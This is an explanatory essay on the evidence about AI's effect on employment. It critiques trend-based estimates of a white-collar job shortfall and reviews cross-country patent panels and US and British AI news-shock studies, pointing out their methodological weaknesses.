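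Irwin and Brown also report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which means it was then about 32.6 million. The path is now, three and a half years later, 0.8 million above that level. If the path rises by more than about 230,000 jobs a year, or 0.7 percent, employment was above it in April 2023. It probably was, since these jobs grew quickly for much of the base period. In that case, some of the later fall was a return to the trend after an unusual boom and would have happened without AI.

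The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, has studied a similar group of sectors (finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services) that normally add jobs steadily outside recessions. These sectors lost jobs on net over three years of solid economic growth, but the decline began long before AI advances threatened widespread job losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

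One of the report's arguments that AI is responsible is that employers are holding back on hiring white-collar workers more than they are laying them off, as one might expect if AI takes over the work of new recruits. But other causes produce the same pattern. Fortune's *Millions of workers are left out* (2025) describes factories that, because of uncertainty about government policy, didn't replace workers who quit or retired. The report's figures on entry-level job postings are better evidence because they include a comparison group. Postings are 3 to 8 percent below their recent average in industries that use AI widely and about level elsewhere.

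Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US to prepare workers for AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). A group with this purpose has some reason to look for large effects. That doesn't make the 1.5 million figure wrong, and anyone with the employment data can repeat the calculation.

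Even if the shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is entirely real, it does not mean that total employment is 1.5 million lower than it would have been. White-collar employment fell by 700,000 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so total employment rose by about 3.7 million. Some people who would have had white-collar jobs presumably now work in the rest of the economy. A regression of total employment on an indicator for the period after ChatGPT's release would not detect this shift, and neither the white-collar figure nor the total measures what those people earn.

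Manufacturing went through something similar in the 2000s. Factories employed 18 percent fewer people in 2006 than in 2000, a loss of 3 million jobs, yet unemployment averaged only 4.6 percent in 2006, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). An interrupted time series would have easily detected the loss, but not how much of it came from the 2001 recession, trade with China or offshoring. To estimate how much trade had contributed, economists needed to compare regions with more and less import competition.

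### How the base years change the gap

Invented figures make it easier to see how much depends on the base period. Suppose a country had the following number of white-collar jobs:

| Year | Jobs (millions) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 26.0 | Expansion |
| 2007 | 27.5 | Peak before a recession |
| 2010 | 25.5 | Bottom of the recession |
| 2019 | 30.0 | Peak before the pandemic |
| 2022 | 32.1 | Hiring boom |
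| 2026 | 31.5 | Latest figure |

The simplest trend is a straight line through the first and last year of the base period. From 2010 to 2019, the country added 4.5 million jobs in nine years, or 0.5 million a year. Seven more years at that pace would bring it to 33.5 million in 2026, so the shortfall is 2 million. Other base periods give other answers:

| Base period | Growth per year (millions) | Predicted jobs in 2026 (millions) | Shortfall (millions) |
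|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 0.21 | 31.5 | 0 |
| 2005–2019 | 0.29 | 32.0 | 0.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.50 | 33.5 | 2.0 |
| 2010–2022 | 0.55 | 34.3 | 2.8 |

The number of jobs in 2026 is the same in every row. A trend that starts at the bottom of a recession counts the recovery as normal growth, and one that ends in a hiring boom counts the boom the same way. The 2010–2019 shortfall also rises from 2.0 to 2.5 million if the trend grows by a fixed percentage each year instead of a fixed number of jobs. A regression that uses every year in the base period would give somewhat different numbers, but they would also depend on the choice of years.

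The period from 2005 to 2019 is a reasonable choice by this standard, because it includes a full recession and recovery and leaves out the hiring boom. Its trend still has to be projected seven years ahead, so small errors in the growth rate add up. The shortfall of 1.5 million is about 210,000 jobs a year over seven years, or roughly 0.7 percent of white-collar employment. If growth had slowed by that much after 2019 for some other reason, such as more retirements, the true shortfall would be zero.

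Researchers had a similar argument about total employment at about the time ChatGPT came out. Payroll employment was more than 5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, and many people blamed the pandemic. Hobijn and Sahin, in *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, call this a misinterpretation of the data and conclude that the count of missing jobs is inflated. The gap and the dispute over it therefore existed before generative AI could have caused the gap.

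Employment in finance, insurance and information has fallen furthest behind both its pre-pandemic and pre-2022 trends, according to the Canadian bank RBC, so the white-collar slowdown is unlikely to be only a product of one base period. RBC still considers it too early to attribute the slowdown to AI. Labor productivity grew by more than 3 percent a year when computers and the internet spread, while the latest quarterly figure RBC cites is an annual rate of 0.8 percent. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because productivity figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

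### Rival causes since 2022

Any change in US employment after November 2022 has at least five possible causes other than AI. The table gives the dates of each, because timing is almost the only evidence a single national series provides for telling the causes apart.

| Cause | When it changed | Can one national series separate it from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Rose from March 2022 to July 2023; cuts began in September 2024, paused after December and resumed in September 2025 | Partly, because rates later fell while AI use kept growing |
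| End of the pandemic hiring boom | From about 2022, with no exact date | No |
| Tax treatment of research spending | Became stricter in 2022; Congress reversed this for US research in July 2025 | Partly, for the same reason as interest rates |
| Tariffs | Rose sharply in 2025 | Only before 2025, when they can't be the cause |
| Immigration enforcement | Tightened in 2025 | Only before 2025, when it can't be the cause |

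The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to almost zero in March 2020, and Quartz (2026) attributes the white-collar hiring boom to those low rates. When rates rose again, firms that had hired too many people in 2021 had reason to stop hiring both because borrowing cost more and because they were overstaffed. Offices may have needed several years to return to a normal size, since they mostly shrank by not replacing people who left.

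The tax change probably mattered most for software. Until 2022, a US company could deduct its software developers' pay from its taxable income in the year it paid them. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years, and could deduct only a tenth in the first year. Suppose a startup has $1 million of revenue and spends all of it on developers. It has made no profit, but it can deduct only $100,000, so it is taxed on $900,000 and owes $189,000 at the 21 percent corporate rate. The change made developers more expensive just before AI coding tools arrived. A fall in developer jobs could therefore come from the tax rule, AI or both, and the timing of the fall does little to show which.

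A national series mixes together the effects of tariffs and immigration enforcement even more thoroughly. Tariffs raise firms' costs, which lowers their demand for workers, while immigration enforcement reduces the number of people available to work. Both can slow employment growth, but immigration enforcement can do so without anyone having trouble finding a job. Smith cites an estimate by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, that the administration's immigration policies could shrink the workforce by 15 million people over ten years. That is ten times the white-collar shortfall, and even a small part of the reduction would change the path of total employment.

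Adding these causes to the regression doesn't help much. Suppose a researcher adds a switch for high interest rates, which turns on in March 2022, next to the switch for ChatGPT, which turns on in November 2022. Until rates come down again, the two switches differ in only eight months. In every other month they are both off or both on, so those months can't show whether interest rates or ChatGPT lowered employment. The regression will still produce a coefficient for each, but both will depend almost entirely on those eight months.

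### After interest rates came down

The policy reversals of 2024 and 2025 are more useful because the possible causes then moved in different directions. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 and resumed in September 2025 after a pause, and Congress eased the tax rule in July 2025, while more firms took up AI. Openings should have kept falling if AI was the main reason for their decline, but should have recovered after some delay if the main reason was interest rates or taxes.

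Openings didn't recover until more than a year after the first cut. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) shows that they reached a low of 6.5 million in December 2025 and were back at 7.3 million by July 2026. In October 2026 there were 7.74 million, higher than a year earlier, when the chart was spreading, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The drop since November 2022 had narrowed from 33 percent to about 28 percent. The openings rate was 4.6 percent, the highest since May 2024.

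The October recovery also doesn't fit a simple story of AI reducing job openings, because it was concentrated in the office jobs that seem most vulnerable to AI. Irwin reports that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Openings in the whole economy rose by only 214,000, so openings in all other sectors combined fell.

This evidence only moderately favors interest rates and taxes over AI as the main cause of the earlier fall. It covers a single recovery, which AI may have made smaller. The tax change came between the two rounds of rate cuts, only two months before the second, so we can't tell from this series which of them helped. The monthly figures are also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics once revised a month's openings down by 221,000, about as much as the rise in October 2026.

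Hiring has not recovered in the same way. In early 2026, when openings were at their lowest since the summer of 2020, Fed Communities (2026) described a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market in which hiring was the slowest since 2013. By October, monthly hires were still only 3.4 percent of employment, and monthly layoffs were 1 percent, close to a record low. Employers advertised 214,000 more jobs in October than in September but hired 104,000 fewer people. Unemployment was about 4.1 percent. With so few layoffs, unemployment can stay low even if firms hire very little, but the slow hiring mainly hurts people who don't yet have a job, such as new graduates.

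## Country comparisons of AI patents and unemployment

Since 2022 the United States has had one path of interest rates and one change in the tax treatment of research, so its national series can't show what would have happened with different rates or tax rules. Other countries raised rates at different times, and many left their tax rules alone. Economists can use these differences by pooling countries into a panel, a dataset that follows each country over several years. With 19 annual figures per country, a panel of 23 countries has 437 observations.

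The usual regression is:

unemployment(c,t) = country(c) + year(t) + b × AI(c,t) + controls(c,t) + error(c,t)

Here c is a country and t is a year. The country fixed effect is a separate constant for each country, which removes anything about the country that stays the same throughout the period, such as its geography or an unchanged labor law. The year fixed effect is a separate constant for each year, which removes anything that affects all countries equally, such as a world recession.

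Including or leaving out these constants can change the sign of b. Take two invented countries:

| | AI patents, year 1 | AI patents, year 2 | Unemployment, year 1 | Unemployment, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 9% |
| Country B | 5,000 | 8,000 | 5% | 5% |

A single line fitted to all four points has a slope of −0.77 points of unemployment per thousand patents, mostly because B has more patents and lower unemployment in both years. With country fixed effects, the regression compares each country only with itself, and the slope is −0.10. With year fixed effects as well, it compares the changes in the two countries. Patents rose by 2,000 more in B than in A, and the change in unemployment was 1 point higher in B, so the slope is +0.50.

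Even the last figure may not be AI's effect, because neither set of constants removes changes specific to one country. Spain's unemployment rate rose from about 8 percent in 2007 to 26 percent in 2013 after its housing boom collapsed, while Germany's fell. If AI patenting grew faster in Germany than in Spain over those years, part of the difference in unemployment will appear in the regression as an effect of AI.

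### The studies disagree about the sign

Most researchers who use such panels measure AI by patents. Mutascu (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and unemployment*, used a threshold model, which estimates one relationship between AI and unemployment when inflation is below a cutoff and another when it is above, with the cutoff estimated from the data. More AI went with lower unemployment when inflation was low and made little difference otherwise. Nguyen and Vo (2022), in a paper also called *Artificial intelligence and unemployment*, used a similar model in which the relationship changes gradually with inflation. They found that AI raised unemployment until inflation reached a threshold, after which the effect shrank. The two results imply opposite effects for a country with low inflation.

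Studies that estimate a single slope also disagree. *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and Unemployment* (Bordot, 2022) found that more AI patents went with higher unemployment, though the link was statistically weaker than the one for industrial robots. *Artificial intelligence and unemployment in high-tech developed countries* (Guliyev, 2023) found that more Google searches about AI went with lower unemployment. *AI and Unemployment* (Yonchev, 2025), a master's thesis, found the same for the worldwide number of AI patents. *Artificial intelligence and unemployment dynamics* (Masoud, 2024) found no significant effect.

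*Artificial intelligence and service, industrial, and agricultural employment* (Algül, 2024) finds a positive link between AI and employment, as does *Artificial Intelligence and Employment in the OECD* (Ahmad, 2025), another master's thesis. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* (Paul, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest panel.

| Study | Countries and years | AI measure | Method | Result |
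|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutascu | 23, 1998–2016 | Patents | Threshold model, lagged instruments | Lower unemployment, only at low inflation |
| Nguyen and Vo | 40, 2000–2019 | Patents | Smooth-transition model | Higher unemployment, less so at high inflation |
| Bordot | 33, 2005–2017 | Patents | Panel regression | Higher unemployment, weak link |
| Guliyev | 24, 2005–2021 | Google searches | Lagged instruments | Lower unemployment |
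| Yonchev | 21, 2001–2020 | Worldwide patents | Lagged instruments | Lower unemployment |
| Masoud | 10, 2015–2023 | Indicators of AI, machine learning and data science | Lagged instruments | No significant effect |
| Algül | 17, 1998–2017 | Patents | Cointegration estimators | Higher employment rate |
| Ahmad | 35, 2013–2022 | Patents, private investment | Year effects only | Higher employment |
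| Paul and colleagues | 133, 2010–2024 | Exposure of each country's jobs | Country and year effects, instrument | Lower unemployment after 2018, no clear effect after 2022 |

Six of the nine panels end before ChatGPT's release, so at best they measure the effects of earlier kinds of AI.

### Large and rich countries have more patents

Ahmad's thesis on 35 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has the clearest result, but the estimates can reflect lasting differences between countries. Ahmad regressed the number of people employed on the number of AI patents, with year effects but no country effects. The result implies 11,540 more people in work for each extra patent. Taken literally, the average country's 515 AI patents a year would account for about 5.9 million of its 15 million jobs. The estimate for private AI investment implies 1.5 million more jobs for every extra $1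 billion, or one job for every $660.

Country size is a much likelier explanation. The United States has far more workers than Iceland and files far more patents. The thesis also splits the estimate by sex, age and sector, and concludes that the gains were concentrated in services and among the middle-aged. But the estimated gains are distributed much like the jobs that already exist:

| Group | Share of the estimated job gain | Share of average employment |
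|---|---|---|
| Men | 54% | 56% |
| Aged 15–24 | 13% | 12% |
| Aged 55–64 | 18% | 16% |
| Services | 85% | 80% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 14% |
| Agriculture | 2% | 5% |

A regression that captured only differences in country size would produce roughly this pattern. Ahmad says the results show correlation, not causation, and recommends country fixed effects for later studies.

Algül avoids the size problem by using the employment rate, the percentage of people aged 15 and over who have a job. A 1 percent rise in AI patents went with an employment rate 0.028 to 0.030 percentage points higher. But the equation has a single constant for all 17 countries, so the estimate still partly compares rich countries with less rich ones. The coefficients on GDP and population are +10.4 and −12.6, so together the two variables act much like GDP per person. The estimators are also meant for series that drift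 together without settling around a fixed level or trend, but Algül's own test classifies every series in the panel as stationary, meaning it doesn't drift this way.

Algül concludes that AI reduces employment in industry and agriculture and that services make up for the losses. However, the sector figures are shares of total employment, which must add up to 100 percent. In one set of estimates, AI's coefficient is +2.12 for services, −1.62 for industry and −0.50 for agriculture, which sum to zero. The shares of industry and agriculture could fall without either sector losing jobs, for example if hospitals hired thousands more people while factories and farms kept all their workers.

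### Patents filed in one country, AI used in another

A country's patent count depends on how researchers assign patents to countries. Ahmad counted applications at each country's patent office, while Algül counted patents by where the inventors live. If an engineer living in Korea files a patent in the United States, Ahmad's method assigns it to the United States and Algül's assigns it to Korea. Neither count shows where firms use the invention. An office worker in Portugal can use a chatbot built in California without changing Portugal's patent count.

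For this reason, Yonchev added up the AI patents of all countries and regressed each country's unemployment on the worldwide total. This solves the border problem, but the AI measure now has the same value for all 21 countries in a given year. The regression therefore can't include year fixed effects, which would absorb the measure. There are about 400 observations of unemployment but only 20 values of the AI measure, so the regression is much closer to a single time series than it seems. The worldwide count rose until 2019, and unemployment in most rich countries fell for much of the 2010s as they recovered from the financial crisis. Yonchev controls for GDP growth, but that may not be enough to remove the effect of such a long recovery.

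The alternatives to patents also have problems. Algül objects to using Google searches as a measure of AI because people can look up "artificial intelligence" even if their country makes or uses little of it. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes a Stanford University score that combines 42 indicators in 8 groups for 36 countries, with weights from a panel of experts. Regressions of unemployment on this score from 2017 to 2023 show no significant short-term effect. A significant effect would have been hard to interpret, because a country can raise its score by training more researchers even if its employers never use AI.

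AI patents in Ahmad's data fall steeply after 2020, probably in part because patent offices publish applications with a delay. In a regression, this drop looks like a sharp decline in AI activity just as economies were reopening after the pandemic.

### When last year's unemployment is in the equation

Unemployment changes slowly, so several of these studies add last year's value to the equation:

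unemployment(c,t) = country(c) + ρ × unemployment(c,t−1) + b × AI(c,t) + error(c,t)

A country's constant is part of its unemployment every year, including last year, so an ordinary regression that leaves out the constants attributes their effect to persistence. Estimating the constants doesn't fully solve this problem when the data cover only a few years, because each estimate includes some of the same errors as last year's unemployment.

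The standard solution is the generalized method of moments (GMM). The researcher first replaces every variable with its change since the previous year, which removes the country constant. Last year's change in unemployment is still correlated with the new error because both contain last year's shock. The researcher therefore predicts that change from the level of unemployment two years ago, before the shock happened. This earlier level is called an instrument, and it is useful only if it predicts the change well.

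When a series is persistent, its earlier level explains little of its next change. If unemployment keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from average each year, the earlier level explains a share of the next change equal to (1 − ρ)/2. That share is 25 percent at ρ = 0.5. Yonchev estimates ρ at 0.89, which gives about 6 percent.

Mutascu, Guliyev and Yonchev all use a version called system GMM, which adds a second equation in levels and uses past changes as instruments for it. Econometricians developed it to deal with weak instruments, but Bun and Windmeijer (2009) showed in *The Weak Instrument Problem of the System GMM Estimator* that the instruments in the second equation can also be weak, for example when permanent differences between countries are as large as the yearly shocks. Weak instruments bias the estimates toward those of the ordinary regression that the method was supposed to correct.

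Yonchev's regression passes the usual checks, including the Hansen test, which checks whether the instruments are consistent with one another but doesn't measure how strong they are. The size of the estimate is more revealing. In the regression, going from the lowest worldwide patent count in the data to the highest lowers unemployment by 0.75 points in the same year. Because 89 percent of any change in unemployment carries over to the next year, the effect builds up to 0.75 / (1 − 0.8877), or about 6.7 points, if patents stay at the higher level. US unemployment was only 3.5 percent in early 2020, so the estimate would imply a rate of about 10 percent without AI.

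Differences in method also give researchers many chances to find a significant result. A researcher who can choose among six AI measures, two outcomes and three estimators can run 36 regressions. Even if AI has no effect, about two of them should look significant at the 5% level by chance. The real number is probably higher, because tests on slow-moving series often produce too many false positives. Letting the slope depend on inflation adds more regressions to choose from.

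### The 133-country panel

Paul and colleagues use both country and year fixed effects and cover the period since ChatGPT's release. They measure each country's exposure to AI by scoring how much AI could affect each occupation, then averaging the scores using the country's mix of occupations in 2010. Two different scoring systems give country rankings that correlate at 0.99, so the measure mainly reflects how many people work in offices and how many on farms. Singapore, Luxembourg and Switzerland rank near the top, and Burundi and Mozambique near the bottom.

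Each country's exposure is fixed over time, so the country effects absorb it, and the regression tests whether unemployment moved differently in more exposed countries after 2018 and again after 2022. After 2018, each extra unit of exposure was associated with unemployment 1.82 points lower, or about 0.6 points lower for a typical difference between countries (one standard deviation, about 0.3 units). The additional change after 2022 was +0.87 points per unit, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.90 to 2.64. For a typical difference in exposure, this interval is consistent with generative AI having lowered unemployment by 0.3 points or raised it by 0.8.

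Paul and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They compared average unemployment in 2014–2016 with the average in 2017–2019 and found that it had already fallen by 2.17 points for each unit of exposure. The years 2018 and 2019 aren't strictly "before" years, but AI use was too limited then to be a likely cause. Rich countries with many office workers were probably still recovering from the financial crisis.

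They argue that the earlier trend can't explain everything, because the estimate without the pandemic years (−2.57) is larger than the trend would predict over six years. But by their own figures, the trend seems to predict more than the whole estimate. The centers of the two windows are three years apart, so the same pace would give a fall of about 4.3 points in six years. Their better argument is that the sign reversed after 2022, when a continuing trend should have kept it negative, though a recovery can end for reasons unrelated to AI.

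The instrument has a similar weakness. To isolate AI's effect after 2022, Paul and colleagues use an index of government readiness for AI, assuming that readiness affects unemployment only through AI. But in the placebo test, unemployment was already falling faster in the readier countries before ChatGPT existed. *AI is coming for our jobs*, a thesis that covers 55 countries from 2010 to 2020 and also uses country and year effects, finds that AI is associated with higher unemployment, mainly in developed countries.

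### The case for comparing countries

National totals have an advantage over comparisons within a country because they include both the jobs that AI eliminates and the jobs that it creates elsewhere in the country. For example, IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries, cites evidence from 23 OECD countries that AI exposure was associated with employment growth in occupations that use computers heavily, but that evidence can't show whether total employment rose.

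A country panel can capture part of the missing intercept, but year fixed effects remove any effect of AI that all countries share. Trade between countries can also distort the result. If Danish call centers use AI to win customers from Swedish ones, the same jobs count twice in the gap between the two countries, as a gain in Denmark and a loss in Sweden.

Panels that use data on AI adoption instead of patents would be more convincing, and some already exist for Europe. Jelonek and Walentek (2025) compared recorded AI use, research spending and unemployment in EU countries, and concluded that AI investment is no immediate cause for concern about unemployment. Wildlock and Göransson controlled for country or region effects and time effects, and found no significant effect of AI use on unemployment or vacancies in European countries and regions. Their data cover only 2021, 2023 and 2024, so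 a slow effect would be hard to detect.

Researchers also need a reason why some countries adopted AI earlier that is unrelated to their labor markets. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem for US commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, by combining AI adoption in each industry with each zone's mix of industries. A zone with many jobs in fast-adopting industries therefore counts as more exposed, for reasons that largely originate outside the zone. They found that AI exposure lowered employment between 2000 and 2020, the opposite of what Algül and Ahmad found for whole countries.

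Applying this to countries is harder because countries with different industries also differ in many other ways, as the placebo test of the 133-country panel shows. Any such study would need several years of data from before adoption, to check that unemployment in early and late adopters was moving in parallel. It would also help if access to AI differed for reasons unrelated to unemployment. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The order had nothing to do with Italian unemployment, but the interruption was too short to show up in annual figures.

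## Shocks to AI patenting in the United States and Britain

Instead of comparing countries, researchers can study one country and use only the surprises in its AI patenting. Suppose AI patents jump in a month when neither recent data nor forecasts pointed to a jump. Interest rates and the business cycle are then less likely to have caused it, so what happens to jobs and wages over the next few years is better evidence of AI's effect. Because the outcomes are national totals, the estimate also includes the missing intercept.

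Economists call this kind of surprise a news shock, an unexpected change in what people know about future technology. Firms and investors may react to a promising invention long before it is in wide use, for example by hiring engineers or building factories. *The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation* (Gazzani and Natoli, 2024) applies this idea to the United States, and *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy* (Evgenidis and Fasianos, 2025) applies it to Britain.

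### Turning patents into surprises

Gazzani and Natoli use a US patent office dataset that scores each patent from 0 to 1 on eight kinds of AI, such as computer vision and speech recognition. They average the eight scores for each patent, then average across all patents filed each month. By 2019 this index was about 5 percent, and about 16 percent of new patents had a score above one half.

Britain had no comparable dataset, so Evgenidis and Fasianos built one. They labeled 1,165 patents by hand and used three quarters of them to train a program to identify AI patents from their wording. The program correctly classified 81 percent of the other 291 patents. They then ran it on all 542,977 patents filed in Britain from 1982 to 2022.

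In the test, the program misclassified 23 percent of ordinary patents as AI patents. If it did this everywhere, the reported AI share would be at least 23 percent even in a year without any AI patents. The reported share for 2003 is just over 10 percent, so the error rate must be lower on the full set, but the test doesn't show how much lower. The total is also hard to reconcile with the yearly shares. Evgenidis and Fasianos count about 190,000 AI patents, or 35 percent of all patents, but the yearly share they report was still only approaching 30 percent in 2022, after two decades of growth.

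Both teams date a patent by when the inventor filed it, because patent offices can take years to grant one. They treat the filing as the moment the news becomes public, but patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after filing, and the US office kept applications filed before late 2000 secret until it granted the patent. At the time of filing, usually only the company and its lawyers know the details, so the company can act on the news but most investors and competitors can't.

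Evgenidis and Fasianos next remove the predictable part of AI patenting. They regress the annual growth of AI filings on its own values in the last four quarters and on the Bank of England's forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. The surprise is the growth that the regression doesn't explain. If filings grew 12 percent and the regression predicted 8 percent, the surprise is 4 percentage points. The forecasts helped predict AI filings, so companies seem to time their applications partly by the economic outlook.

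Gazzani and Natoli don't remove the forecasts, but they test whether forecasts predict the AI index and find no sign that they do. In a presentation from October 2024, they also compare the index with 18 series of other shocks, such as changes in oil supply, taxes and monetary policy. They report no correlation with these, but their table shows a correlation of −0.21 between the unpredicted part of the index and one measure of news about technology in general. One failure in 18 tests is about what chance would produce, but it is odd for AI news to move in the opposite direction to technology news.

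The index fails two more important tests. It still correlates with the total number of patents and with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labor, capital and other inputs doesn't explain. Both correlations are weak, and each variable adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the share of the index's variation that the regression explains. But TFP is also one of the outcomes the index is used to explain, so if productivity was already rising when AI patents jumped, some of the later gains may have had nothing to do with AI.

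### Tracing the effects of a surprise

To follow jobs and wages after a surprise, Gazzani and Natoli use local projections:

outcome(t+h) = a_h + b_h × shock(t) + controls(t−1) + error(t+h)

Here h is the number of months since the shock. Each h from 0 to 60 has its own regression, so each outcome has 61 estimates of b. Together, these estimates form an impulse response, the estimated path of an outcome after a shock. If b_24 for employment is 0.2, employment two years after a one-unit shock is 0.2 percent higher than it would have been without the shock.

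In the US study, shock(t) is the AI index itself, and the controls include the past 12 months of the index, of the outcome and of other variables such as share prices. The regression therefore estimates AI's effect using only the part of the index that the controls can't predict. This reduces the risk of a spurious regression, because the index rises throughout the sample but its unpredictable part should have little trend.

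Evgenidis and Fasianos use a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that relates every variable in one quarter to all the variables in the previous few quarters. They apply the equations repeatedly to estimate effects further ahead. For example, if a single variable keeps 90 percent of its value each quarter, 81 percent of a shock remains after two quarters and about 12 percent after five years. A local projection would estimate the five-year effect directly, from observations five years apart.

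VARs usually give more precise estimates than local projections, but a small error in a VAR's equations compounds with each step. A VAR with four quarterly lags, like the British one, can miss an effect that takes three years to begin. Gazzani and Natoli chose local projections because AI probably spreads slowly and irregularly.

The unexplained part of a quarter's data in a VAR mixes AI news with every other shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Evgenidis and Fasianos use the surprise in AI filings as an instrument to isolate the part that comes from AI news. This works if the surprise is correlated with AI news and uncorrelated with every other shock in the same quarter. The second condition is an assumption that the data can't fully test. The VAR covers 1971 to 2022, but the instrument starts only in 1997, when the Bank of England's GDP forecasts become available, so they identify the AI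 shock from 102 quarters.

The US sample's 480 months also contain only eight separate five-year periods. If the outcome data stop at the end of 2019, like the rest of the sample, only patents filed before 2015 can affect the five-year estimates, which excludes most of the recent wave of machine learning.

### Jobs and wages rise in the US estimates

A positive shock to AI patenting is followed, after a delay, by higher industrial production, employment, hours and hourly earnings. In a later version of the presentation, which Gazzani and Natoli gave at the International Monetary Fund in November 2024, production, employment and wages rise about two years after the shock. Consumer prices fall slightly, as one would expect if the technology makes production cheaper. TFP rises gradually and is highest after five years, the last period they estimate, so the true peak could be later.

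In data from 2006 to 2019, job openings and layoffs both rise after a shock, while fewer people quit. Openings rise more than layoffs, which fits the increase in employment. Gazzani and Natoli suggest that firms are replacing some workers with others whose skills go better with the new technology. Employment gains are larger for people with more education.

Gazzani and Natoli also rank 13 industries by AI exposure and find that employment effects differ little between the most and least exposed. Wages seem to grow more in the less exposed industries. They conclude that the growth AI brings to the whole economy outweighs the jobs it displaces. But a general boom that happened to coincide with AI patenting would also raise employment in every industry. A large difference between exposed and unexposed industries would have been better evidence that the shock is about AI.

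The wage result also seems to depend on how AI enters the regression. In the main estimates, the chart for hourly earnings has a scale from −0.05 to 0.2 percent. When the growth rate of the AI index replaces its level, the scale runs from −0.15 to 0.05 percent, so the wage gain appears to vanish or even reverse. The equivalent chart for employment still lies mostly above zero, so the gain in jobs seems more reliable than the gain in pay.

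The paper's detailed results on who gains are more mixed than its summary, which describes a loss of labor income and wealth for the bottom half. The bottom half's share of wealth falls and stays lower, but the bottom quarter's share of labor income falls only temporarily. Shares of total income barely change. In absolute terms, income rises for every group but wealth does not. One likely reason is that new technology raises the value of companies, and people in the bottom half own little stock.

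AI shocks account for about 20 percent of the variation in industrial production and consumer prices at a five-year horizon. In October 2024, Gazzani and Natoli concluded that AI "has not been a major driver of the US economy", but a month later, with what look like the same estimates, they called its contribution "not trivial".

### Britain's productivity gains come at once

In Britain, TFP rises in the same quarter as the AI shock, by up to 0.15 percent, and then falls part of the way back. Evgenidis and Fasianos compare this with studies of technology news in general, which find peaks of 0.25 to 0.40 percent. Output and consumption are 0.3 percent higher at their peak, after about six quarters, and investment is 0.6 percent higher. Unemployment falls and is lowest after about two years. Real wages rise immediately and stay higher.

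| | United States (Gazzani and Natoli) | Britain (Evgenidis and Fasianos) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Monthly, 1980–2019 | Quarterly, 1971–2022 |
| AI measure | Average AI content of new patents | Growth in the number of AI patents, 1997–2022 |
| Economic forecasts | Tested but not removed | Removed |
| Method | Local projections | Vector autoregression |
| TFP | Rises slowly, highest after five years | Rises at once, then partly falls back |
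| Jobs | Employment rises after about two years | Unemployment falls, lowest after about two years |
| Wages | Rise after about two years | Rise at once |

Evgenidis and Fasianos think that TFP rises quickly because AI patents mostly describe software, which firms can put to use faster than new machines or drugs. The best evidence for this is their finding that after a shock to non-AI patents, TFP stays flat for a year and then rises gradually.

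They also cite a study in which a generative AI tool made call center workers about 15 percent more productive as soon as they had it. But almost all the patents in the British data are older than such tools. About half of the AI patents concern computer vision and about a third speech recognition. Firms often have to build such inventions into cameras, phones or cars before anyone can use them.

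The speed of software also can't explain why the two countries differ. The US study covers the same eight kinds of AI, and US TFP took five years to peak. Earlier technologies took years or even decades to show up in economic data because businesses first had to change how they worked, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. It is hard to see why British firms would have put AI to use so much faster than American ones.

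A more likely explanation is that the British surprise still includes things other than AI news. The Bank of England bases its forecasts on data from the previous quarter, so the forecasts can't remove anything firms learn during the quarter itself. If a surge of orders arrives in May, firms may file more patents and produce more before the end of June. Measured TFP would rise too, because firms get more out of the same machines and staff when they are busy. The main British TFP series corrects for this only during the pandemic.

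Evgenidis and Fasianos repeat the analysis for 1998 to 2020 with a TFP series that corrects for how heavily firms use their machines. TFP still jumps at first, then settles about 0.05 percent higher than before. Heavier use of machines therefore doesn't explain the whole rise, but the lasting gain is only a third of the 0.15 percent peak in the main estimate.

Other checks also weaken the case for immediate gains. With a control for non-AI patents, GDP, wages and hours fall at first, unemployment stays flat, and the expansion comes only later. Evgenidis and Fasianos attribute this to firms reorganizing and putting off hiring. Tax changes also predict AI filings, and with controls for surprises in tax and monetary policy, some effects come later and are weaker. The results with these controls look more like the US results, where labor market gains come slowly.

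The industry results raise another doubt. A shock to AI patents from manufacturing explains 23 percent of the variation in GDP after six years, but a shock to all AI patents explains only 16 percent. This is strange because the total includes the manufacturing patents. Most manufacturing patents come from makers of computers, communication equipment and other electronics. The manufacturing shock may therefore reflect the ups and downs of the electronics industry, which affect GDP whether or not the patents involve AI.

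The British study also uses 68 percent uncertainty bands, which are narrower than the 90 or 95 percent bands in most research. If the true effect were zero, a 68 percent band would still exclude zero about a third of the time. Local projections on the British data give similar but more erratic paths, which are no longer statistically significant at longer horizons.

### Shocks from news coverage

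Patents miss much of what people learn about AI. Newspapers cover model releases, new laws and warnings about job losses, and two studies from 2026 use that coverage as their measure of AI.

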